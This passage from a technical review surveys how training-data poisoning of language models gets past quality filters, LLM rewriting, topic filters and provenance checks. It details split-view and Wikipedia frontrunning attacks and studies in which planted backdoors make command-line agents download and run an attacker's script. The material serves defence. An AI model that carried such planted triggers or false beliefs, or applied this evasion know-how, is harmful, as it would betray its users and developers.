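| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 1.2% | 84.8% | 79.6% |

Poison Fountain text passes the FineWeb and C4 filters at a higher rate than the unfiltered crawl, partly because it is in English and most of the crawl is not. Among crawled pages that pass the language check, 33.2% get through FineWeb and 46.8% through C4. In this fairer comparison, FineWeb removes a larger share of the poison than of ordinary pages, but C4 does not.

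The difference comes mostly from Gopher's requirement that most words contain a letter, which accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text and which C4 lacks. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 looked like technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. Real documentation fails the rule even more often. FineWeb kept only 1.6% of the poison that resembled documentation, which implies that it kept roughly two-thirds of the other poison, much of which resembled news stories. A developer who relaxed the rule to keep more manuals would also let in more of the poison.

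The 0.1% figure for DCLM is less reassuring than it looks, because the pipeline keeps very little text of any kind. On its own, the pipeline's learned classifier would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the crawl. In the full pipeline, rules about form removed most of the poison before the classifier ran.

No step in these pipelines detected the errors. FineWeb kept 27 of the hand-checked texts, and 23 of those were faulty. A perplexity filter would not have helped, because the poisoned text had a lower median perplexity (31) than FineWeb's own text (42).

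Filtering worked even less well on code. StarCoder2's filters passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Nearly all of the poisoned code was syntactically valid, and it referred to missing libraries less often than real code did. About 65% of the checked samples that passed were faulty, almost the same share as before filtering. However, the StarCoder2 pipeline takes files from code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves web pages, so this result matters only if somebody uploads the code to a repository. Another anti-AI tool already automates such uploads.

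Checking correctness directly is harder. The team gave six language models the same instructions as the human reviewers. In judging whether a document was faulty, the best model agreed with the reviewers 80% of the time, while labeling every document faulty would have matched them 68% of the time. The models most often missed faults that require reading the whole document, such as broken logic. None of the six was among the strongest models available. A stronger one might do better, but running it over a whole corpus would take far more compute than running a fastText classifier.

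Filters did much better against crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One, Nepenthes, writes text with a Markov chain, choosing each word based on what followed the previous ones in a sample text, so phrases sound plausible but paragraphs make no sense. Another, Iocaine, produces little more than titles and links. At most 6.7% of the pages from either tool passed any of the three pipelines.

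That success also depended on layout. A blogger's tarpit, which also used Markov text, passed FineWeb 69% of the time and C4 64%. The researchers rebuilt it and changed one feature of the formatting or wording at a time. The text was always nonsense, but its pass rate under FineWeb ranged from 0% to 91.9%. The DCLM classifier rejected nearly all of it.

Real corpora still contain very little of this material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that were openly serving it, and only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. A search of two FineWeb batches with more than 443 million documents found one Nepenthes page. Since general degradation depends on the percentage of poison, these amounts are very unlikely to harm a model.

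These filters don't seem to remove more targeted poison at a much higher rate than clean text. The team also tested data from three published backdoor attacks, on film reviews, code completion and chatbot safety training, against clean versions of the same documents. Survival rates for poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more of the poisoned version survived. The attackers had designed two of these datasets for fine-tuning rather than for the web, so the test shows only that triggers and harmful answers have little effect on what the filters remove.

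### Good style and bad content

A classifier that scores style can rate a document too high or too low. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, changing only the presentation. They scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

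The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The usual threshold for keeping a page is 3. The abstract reports that FineWeb-Edu would reverse its decision on about 7% of the pages, but the detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. In either case, most pages remained below the threshold.

Some of that increase may be deserved, because a clearer page can be more educational. But when three human readers each applied the same criteria to 100 pages chosen because their scores had changed the most, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the language model that had supplied the original grades. The small classifier therefore seems to have picked up part of its upward bias from the large model.

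Classifiers can also concentrate unwanted documents instead of removing them. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from standard AI tests, with their answers, among 99,965 web pages and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed every question from two of the three tests in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make those questions about 20 times as common in the training data as on the web, while keeping the top half would only double their share. The team's own classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour the test questions.

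Filtering may also have increased the share of test questions in a real corpus. Godey and colleagues estimate that the training data of the first OLMo model contained about 1% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, and that the training data of OLMo 2, which included DCLM text, contained 24%. The two corpora also differed in other ways, so filtering may explain only part of the increase.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with poisoned documents in place of test questions. The DCLM classifier probably ranks the test questions highly because they resemble its good examples, with a short question followed by a direct answer. Poison for a chatbot often has the same form, so a page consisting of one poisoned question and answer could well end up in the top tier, which some developers repeat several times. The risk is smaller for a comment on a long page, where the surrounding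 text determines most of the score.

Developers could train several classifiers on different examples of good text and drop pages that the classifiers score very differently. This might catch a page that imitates one style, but it wouldn't catch a false claim in a well-written page that all the classifiers score highly. It would also remove some ordinary text, such as the news articles that the DCLM classifier marks down.

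### Rewriting the web

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, rewrote mathematical web pages and code for Olmo 3's midtraining stage. To test how rewriting affects poison, Graf and colleagues added four kinds of poison to pages that had passed the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

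| What the attacker needs to survive | Share of documents in which it did |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a copy of the preceding instructions | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful question and answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the gibberish and most of the triggers, because the model treated them as noise. If an attacker got 2,500 gibberish documents into the data, only about 30 would keep both the trigger and the random characters. This is a strong defence against backdoors with odd-looking triggers, and it works without knowing the trigger. It would probably be less effective against a trigger made of ordinary words, because the rewriting model would be less likely to change them.

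Claims survived because rewriting is meant to preserve a page's meaning. About two-thirds of the brand preferences survived, and a false claim in fluent prose should survive at a similar rate. Rewriting would also put the claim in the style that raised quality scores in the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. Developers usually rewrite pages that have already passed the quality filter. If they rewrote pages before filtering them, some poisoned pages that the filter would have rejected could get in.

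The protection also disappears if the developer trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones. Replacing the originals entirely would take a great deal of computation, because a model has to generate every token of the new corpus, and it would expose the whole corpus to that model's errors and biases.

### Filters for a known topic

A topic filter looks for a subject the developer has defined in advance. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI labs use some basic filtering for safety, though this filtering can be narrow. For its Beam model, Reflection removed sexual content and unwanted personal data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defers detectors for individual harms to future models.

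*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a filter that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

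The researchers then trained models from scratch with and without the filter. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter reduced accuracy above chance by about a third. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

A poison detector that does well on artificial examples may fail on real data. Claude had ranked first on the researchers' machine-written test documents, but adding it as a second check on the small model's decisions made the filter useless. A model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

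In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a 550-billion-token corpus for knowledge related to biological weapons in two stages. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two terms from a long list and kept the rest, about 92% of the corpus, without further checks. A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, could then judge the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

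For most of the corpus, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every document the search had flagged. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on the biology test, with little loss elsewhere. EleutherAI, which ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute, concludes in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

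The same design may not stop poison. Knowledge of a scientific field is spread over a great many documents, so a filter that misses a few percent of them can still keep a model from learning the field, but a backdoor may need only 250 poisoned documents. Most poisoning objectives are also behaviours, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. EleutherAI notes that filtering has not seemed to work for toxic language.

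Even when a filter is meant to remove knowledge, a small amount of missed text may matter. *DETER* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers' usual filtering approach removed medical text from pretraining. At the largest scale tested, further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or about 100 short documents, was enough for the filtered model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. However, predicting a paper's text is easier than answering questions about it, and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still scored below the unfiltered model on their biology test after training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

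Topic filters are best suited to catching poisoning that aims to make a model comply with harmful requests, since the poisoned documents contain harmful answers. A weapons filter should remove a document that explains how to make a nerve agent, whether or not it contains a trigger. It would miss answers about fraud or stalking, and a model might learn from those to comply with other harmful requests too. The developer would need a filter for every category of request that the model should refuse.

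A filter that removes weapons information could limit the damage from a backdoor even if it missed the text that planted the backdoor, because a model that never learned the relevant facts can give little help when it obeys a dangerous request. This protection is weaker when the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

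The two-stage design might also help against malicious commands. A text search could pick out pages with instructions to download and run a program, and a larger model could check only those. Many would be legitimate installation guides, so the model would have to recognise which commands are dangerous. Nobody appears to have tested this on poisoned documents.

Chen and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on known harmful documents and flagged any text that this copy predicted much better than the original did. After an incident, a developer with a few hundred confirmed poisoned documents could train the copy on those instead. This might find reworded versions that deduplication misses, but it would require running two language models over the corpus.

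Topic filters are of little use against poisoning that plants false claims or brand preferences, because they would also delete every legitimate page on the subject. For a few sensitive subjects, such as vaccines, a developer could accept that loss on the open web and keep only pages from publishers it trusts. Topic filters can't target poisoning that spreads diffuse sentiment or causes general degradation, because it has no fixed subject.

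## Provenance and integrity checks

A fluent false claim contains little that a content filter can detect, but a developer can also check the text's provenance, a record of where it came from, who could write to the source and what has changed since collection. Provenance checks assume that poison enters the dataset by a different route from clean data, either because somebody swaps the data after collection or because the poison comes from a source that strangers can edit.

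Suppose a corpus contains an encyclopaedia article which states that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. A developer can ask three questions about it:

- Is this the text that the corpus's makers originally collected? The developer can find out by comparing the text's hash, or fingerprint, with one computed at collection. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved that exact text.
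- Who could have written it? This takes a record of the source, including the site, the date and whether editing required an account.
- Is it true, and harmless to train on? Hashes, signatures and source records are no help here. The article may come from a respected site and be unchanged since collection, and the Nile is still longer.

### Datasets distributed as web addresses

To save storage and avoid privacy and copyright problems, the makers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can change what users receive without changing the list. If a site owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers call this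 split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content.

In 2022 the team checked every domain in ten datasets to see whether it had expired. Of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, 0.71% were on expired domains. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. Far fewer may be enough, since replacing 1,000 images in a local simulation made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker could not change the captions.

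New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team registered six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

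Text corpora are less exposed to split-view poisoning because their makers can usually publish the text itself, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. But an attacker who takes over an expired domain can still put poisoned text on it before the next crawl.

### Publishing hashes

The remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose for split-view poisoning has three steps:

1. When the dataset's makers first download an image, they compute its hash and publish it next to the address.
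2. When a user downloads the image later, the user's software computes the hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the software discards the image.

A hash check catches every replacement made after the first download, so its recall on split-view poison is 100%. It misses images that were already poisoned by then, and dataset makers who add hashes years later may certify the attacker's version. Users also have to trust the list. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs, like those that record website security certificates, so that nobody can quietly give different lists to different users.

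The main drawback of checking hashes is that it discards clean data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Site owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. If nearly all of the changes were harmless, the check had a false positive rate of about 62%. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to a picture, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

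Hash checks would probably work less well for web pages than for images, since a new date or sidebar changes the hash of the whole page. A developer could hash only the main text, but correcting a spelling mistake would still change the hash.

Only some datasets include hashes. The team contacted the makers of all ten datasets, and six datasets then began to include SHA-256 hashes. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they saw. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

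Publishing hashes is also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes at the time of the study, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset could verify them.

### Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

Training corpora use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a bad edit that is live when the software copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if volunteers revert it on the site within minutes, as they often do with vandalism. When Carlini and colleagues did their study, the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore time an edit to appear shortly before the article was copied, which the researchers call frontrunning.

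*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* uses past edits and reversions, rather than a live attack, to estimate that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. Account bans and limits on editing would lower that figure, and repeated attempts on the same article would raise it, but the estimate ignores both. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to edit nearly 4,000 in about a day, and someone would very likely notice. A few false claims about one subject would be much easier to slip in. Wikipedias in smaller languages are often more exposed. The median estimate across the Wikipedias studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

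One remedy is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. The attacker then can't predict when a given article will be copied and has to keep the malicious edit in place until it is. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so if copying takes 24 hours, a single edit has about a 10% chance of being present when its article is copied.

That is higher than 6.5%, but the remedy is still useful because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious estimate for an attacker whose timing may be off by as much as an hour. About half of the reverted edits last more than five minutes, so an attacker with nearly perfect timing could succeed around half the time, and random order removes the benefit of that timing.

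The other remedy is a delay:

1. The site takes its snapshot but does not publish it.
2. It waits, for example for a day, while volunteers go on reviewing edits.
3. It applies to the snapshot any corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait. Accepting corrections from everyone would let an attacker delete good text.
4. It publishes the corrected snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. A delay seems the better choice because it also catches vandalism that was not timed to the snapshot. Both remedies depend on a volunteer recognising the edit as bad, so they are weaker for articles with little activity, languages with few moderators and subtle changes that look like improvements.

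Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. There is little sign that the snapshots changed soon afterwards. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, issued *AI Data Security*, guidance that still describes the snapshots as taken at known times. But it relies on the 2023 research for its estimate of the risk, so it may be repeating an older description.

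### Web pages with no trusted original

Neither hashing nor moderation works for ordinary web pages, because there is no trusted first version of a page to hash and no moderator responsible for the whole web. Pages also change so much for legitimate reasons that a large change is weak evidence of an attack.

The NSA recommends relying on consensus, for example by keeping a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. Consensus works better for images than for text, because many true facts appear on only one or two pages, and anyone who can post comments automatically can make a false claim appear on hundreds. Carlini and colleagues also mention the idea but leave the details to future work. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check their data not to use web-crawled datasets until better infrastructure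 exists.

Graf and colleagues suggest three more specific defences against poisoned comments but have not shown how much poison any of them would remove.

Comment-aware extraction separates visitors' comments from the main text and either deletes them or filters them more strictly, for instance by age. A developer has to do this while the page code is still available, because the extracted text no longer shows where the article ends and the comments begin. Recognising comments may be fairly easy. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments that the team found, so rules for a handful of platforms should cover most of them. The attacker could move to the remaining platforms, or to forums, where visitors' posts are the main text and deleting them would remove the page's content.

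Source weighting makes the model train less often on pages where anyone can post without an account. If such pages had a tenth of the normal weight, an attacker would have to place 2,500 poisoned documents for the model to train on 250 of them on average. The model would also train on 90% less of everything else on those pages, including good answers to technical questions. Developers could keep more of this useful material by giving the pages normal weight but not repeating them as they do their best documents.

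Neither version works if the developer rates whole sites. A well-known newspaper would be rated highly, and if it allows reader comments, a poisoned comment would get the same rating. The record has to identify the source of each passage, such as the journalist for the article and an anonymous visitor for the comment. Source weighting therefore depends on separating comments from articles during text extraction, even on highly rated sites.

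The third defence compares crawls of the same page over time and treats newly added visitor text as riskier. The developer would have to do this before deduplication, which in the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the latest version of a page. The comparison fails for new pages, which have no earlier version, and an attacker can evade it by waiting until a comment is no longer new. Nearly all new comments are harmless, so being new is weak evidence of poisoning. The same passage being added to hundreds of unrelated pages between two crawls would be more suspicious.

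Website owners can also make bulk poisoning harder by requiring an account to comment or limiting how fast one visitor can post. In a test by Graf and colleagues, WordPress with its default settings accepted anonymous comments posted by software. Because so many sites use WordPress, a change to its defaults could reach many of them.

### Records for a fine-tuning set

A fine-tuning set has few enough sources that a developer can record who supplied each example. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the change. This recommendation explicitly covers data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The signed changes go into a log that people can add to but not edit. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate, and stop and audit the data if verification fails.

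The guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guide. One of the guide's recommendations is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model forgets the poison. This now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues found later that year that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had little effect on a backdoor.

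Contributor records are most useful once a reviewer has found one poisoned example. If 200 contractors each wrote 500 examples of a 100,000-example set, then at a minute per example, reading the rest of that contractor's work takes about a day, while reading the whole set takes ten months. The developer can also cap how much any one person supplies. But 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5, so the cap would have to be very low. An attacker with several accounts could also get around it.

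Many developers also fine-tune on public datasets, whose owners can update them at any time. Pinning a dataset means naming one exact version, usually by its hash, so that later changes don't reach the training run. As with image datasets, the software has to check that it received that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four leading coding agents, disclosed in September 2026. The agents pinned each plugin to a reviewed version of its code but never verified that the code they received matched it. Pinning also doesn't protect against poison that was already in the dataset when the developer chose the version.

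Signed releases protect against tampering in transit, but not against an attacker who obtains the publisher's credentials. Software has had several such cases. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a security company's account of a computer worm, reports that in June 2026 attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages, which carried integrity signatures. Malicious code has also reached users through other official channels. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents, on the public Python repository PyPI, stole users' cloud credentials. Dataset publishers use similar accounts and keys, so the same thing could happen to them.

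A developer who starts from somebody else's model has to check the checkpoint (the file of saved parameters) as well as the data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoning either one can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Their warning is about coding agents, which often already have permission to run commands.

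A perfect record of the training data would not reveal every bad checkpoint. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, without using any poisoned examples. A hash from the original developer would expose an edit made after release. If there is no trusted hash, frontier AI agents can spot such edits by examining the checkpoint's parameters, Microsoft found.

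The NSA advises buyers to ask suppliers of datasets and models for a formal certification that their data contains no known compromised material. This gives suppliers a reason to check for poisoned data, but a supplier that fails to find it can still sign honestly.

### When a trusted contributor turns hostile

Poisoned data can enter a training set even when every control works as designed. A contractor could pass a background check, write good examples for a year and then add 90 poisoned ones. The hashes would match, the signature would be genuine and the log would show the right person. The background check would also have been correct when the developer did it.

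A stolen account produces the same provenance records as an account used by its owner. According to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used a compromised contributor account in June 2026 to add malicious files to a Microsoft code repository. Stronger login checks can prevent this kind of theft, but they can't stop a malicious contributor who uses their own account.

Requiring a second person to approve each contribution would force a malicious contractor to find an accomplice or fool a reviewer. Fooling the reviewer may not be hard, because experienced engineers found only 4% of the code examples whose triggers the attacker had adapted to each program. Having several contractors supply examples of every task may help more. In the *PoisonForge* experiments, all ten examples of the targeted task were poisoned, so a reviewer had no clean ones to compare them with. If three other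 people had written examples of the same task, a name that only one contractor kept mentioning would stand out.

If the developer catches the contractor, the log makes it easy to remove all the contractor's examples from future datasets. Models already trained on those examples still contain the backdoor. The NSA therefore recommends tracking which data went into each model, including data inherited by models that other developers built on top of it, since all of these models may need testing or retraining.

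## What clean post-training leaves of poison that pretraining filters missed

Some poison will get past any filter or provenance check on a web-scale corpus, and post-training on more carefully chosen data does not reliably remove it. Clean post-training removed a planted brand preference fairly well but did badly against a planted command. If it worked reliably, a developer could filter the web loosely and put most of the detection effort into the far smaller fine-tuning set. That would require clean examples to overwrite what a model has learned from poisoned ones, even when the two have little in common.

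### Four objectives at the same poisoning rate

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, aimed at one of four objectives. Three were backdoors that would make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests, and the fourth was a preference for a product or a false fact. They then trained every model on clean conversations, using supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

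The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. When the prompt contained the trigger, the finished models wrote gibberish up to 100% of the time, and without it they looked the same as unpoisoned models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in the larger models it leaked more text than a hand-written extraction prompt extracted from clean ones. Models poisoned with a preference or a false fact remained biased towards the attacker's answer after both stages of post-training.

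Only harmful compliance left no measurable effect. The poisoned models could not answer harmful requests coherently even before any safety training, so post-training had no working backdoor to remove. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this objective requires more poison or a more capable model.

The gibberish attack worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at the original 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. A filter that caught 99% of the poison in the original experiment would therefore have left enough to plant a backdoor that survives post-training.

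Further pretraining on clean text can weaken a backdoor, but slowly and unpredictably. Souly and colleagues planted their language switch in a half-trained model, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. In three runs, the backdoor's success rate started near 100% but fell at different speeds, and the run that fell faster at first later had a higher success rate than another. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long the backdoor will last.

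### A brand preference that mostly fades

Graf and colleagues measured the brand preferences they had planted before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. They gave each model two versions of an answer, identical except for the brand favoured, and recorded how often the model assigned the higher probability to the attacker's version. The table shows the increase in this rate over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, for poison in a user-and-assistant format.

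| Parameters | 0.1% poison: before | 0.1% poison: after | Share remaining | 0.001% poison: before | 0.001% poison: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the 0.1% rate, the poison shifted all five pretrained models by about the same amount, but fine-tuning removed much more of the shift from the larger ones, even though they had seen more poison. Each model was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the largest saw about 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest 2.6 million.

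For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, changing the amount of poison a hundredfold made almost no difference after fine-tuning (2.6 points against 2.3). A filter that caught 99% of the poison would therefore have added very little to what fine-tuning achieved.

The remaining shifts are small enough to be partly noise, since the test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three brand pairs, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the shift than the larger one. When the poison had no labels marking question and answer, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below its clean counterpart. The measure also compares prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often a model would recommend the brand in its own words.

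### A malicious command that survives

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous objective, using poison that taught models to download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, and turned them into command-line agents. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work, then preference training on safety data and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

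One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent will read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee's ordinary request can contain such a path, so the attacker does not need to do anything after poisoning the corpus.

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their headline measure, Pass@32, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its 32 replies contains the malicious command. This can make a rare behaviour look common. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of containing the command, 48% of prompts would count as successes. They defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate, which is the share of all replies that contain the command, better reflects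 the risk each time an agent encounters the trigger.

| Parameters | File path: at least once in 32 | File path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the file path, the single-try rate ranged from 37% to 62% in the largest model and from 1.5% to 26% in the middle one. Models trained the same way without poison never issued the command.

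Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the file path, the 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the pretrained model not having learned the chat format used in the test. Before fine-tuning, Pass@32 ranged from 1.3% to 85% across the three runs, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

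Paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents triggered the file-path backdoor about as often as paths that appeared in them. A developer who found some of the documents and blocked the paths in them would therefore not have disabled the backdoor.

Much less poison had much less effect. Using the rare string and the largest model, the team made a single run at each of three rates:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | At least once in 32 | Single try |
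|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The slight rise at the lowest rate is probably noise. A single-try rate of 0.07% is about one reply in 1,400, which could still matter for an agent with many users. In separate runs with 250 poisoned documents, no agent ever issued the command. That number was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but their documents were about eight times as long.

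### Rules in prose and sample dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote some of the poison as sample dialogues, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. They wrote the rest as technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that states the rule connecting the trigger to the command. The figures above are all for the prose. For the dialogues, the largest model's Pass@32 was only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string.

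The prose should also be harder to filter out. A text search can find dialogues on any subject by the markers between their turns, but the prose documents have no common layout and cover many of the subjects found in real technical writing. This is inferred from how the documents look, because the team added them to an already filtered corpus and did not measure how many a filter would catch.

The prose documents do all contain the address of the attacker's script. The agent can only produce that address if it has memorised it, so the attacker has to repeat it. A defender could extract every instruction to download and run a program, then count how many pages give each address. Popular installers would have the highest counts, but an obscure address on thousands of pages about unrelated subjects would look odd. Nobody seems to have tried this on poisoned data.

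Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose poison worked better because it teaches something like a fact, while a dialogue teaches a way of responding. Clean post-training consists largely of dialogues, so it can easily overwrite a response learned from other dialogues, but it is unlikely to contradict a statement about what to do with a certain file path. None of the chat formats in the dialogue poison matched the finished agent's, which may also have made the behaviour less likely to carry over.

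Research on planting false beliefs supports this explanation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter chat model on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated a falsehood as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, although the documents did not resemble those tasks. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single account.

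Challenging the model weakened false beliefs more easily when they contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A rule about an obscure file path contradicts nothing else in the corpus, so it should be more durable. But Slocum and colleagues planted the false beliefs in an already post-trained model, so their experiment does not test whether such beliefs survive post-training. The prose documents came in more styles than the dialogues, which may also explain part of the gap between the two forms of poison.

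### Why size has opposite effects

The brand preference faded more in larger models, but the malicious command appeared more often in them. Several differences between the two studies could explain this.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Objective | Brand preference, no trigger | Malicious command on a trigger |
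| Pretraining text | 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens for every model |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety data | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, much of it on command-line work |
| Measure | Which of two prepared answers is more probable | Whether the model writes the command |

The range of model sizes does not explain the difference, because the two ranges overlap. Between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, Pass@32 for the file path rose from 13.1% to 51.9%. Graf and colleagues' two largest models fall within that range but kept almost none of their preference.

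Training length may explain part of the rise. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so the smallest was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25. Damage varied with training length in Halder and colleagues' general-degradation runs, and the same could be true of backdoors.

In additional runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model an amount of text suited to its size and the same 50,000 rare-string documents. Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs, but they are a reason for caution about claiming that pass@32 rises steadily with model size.

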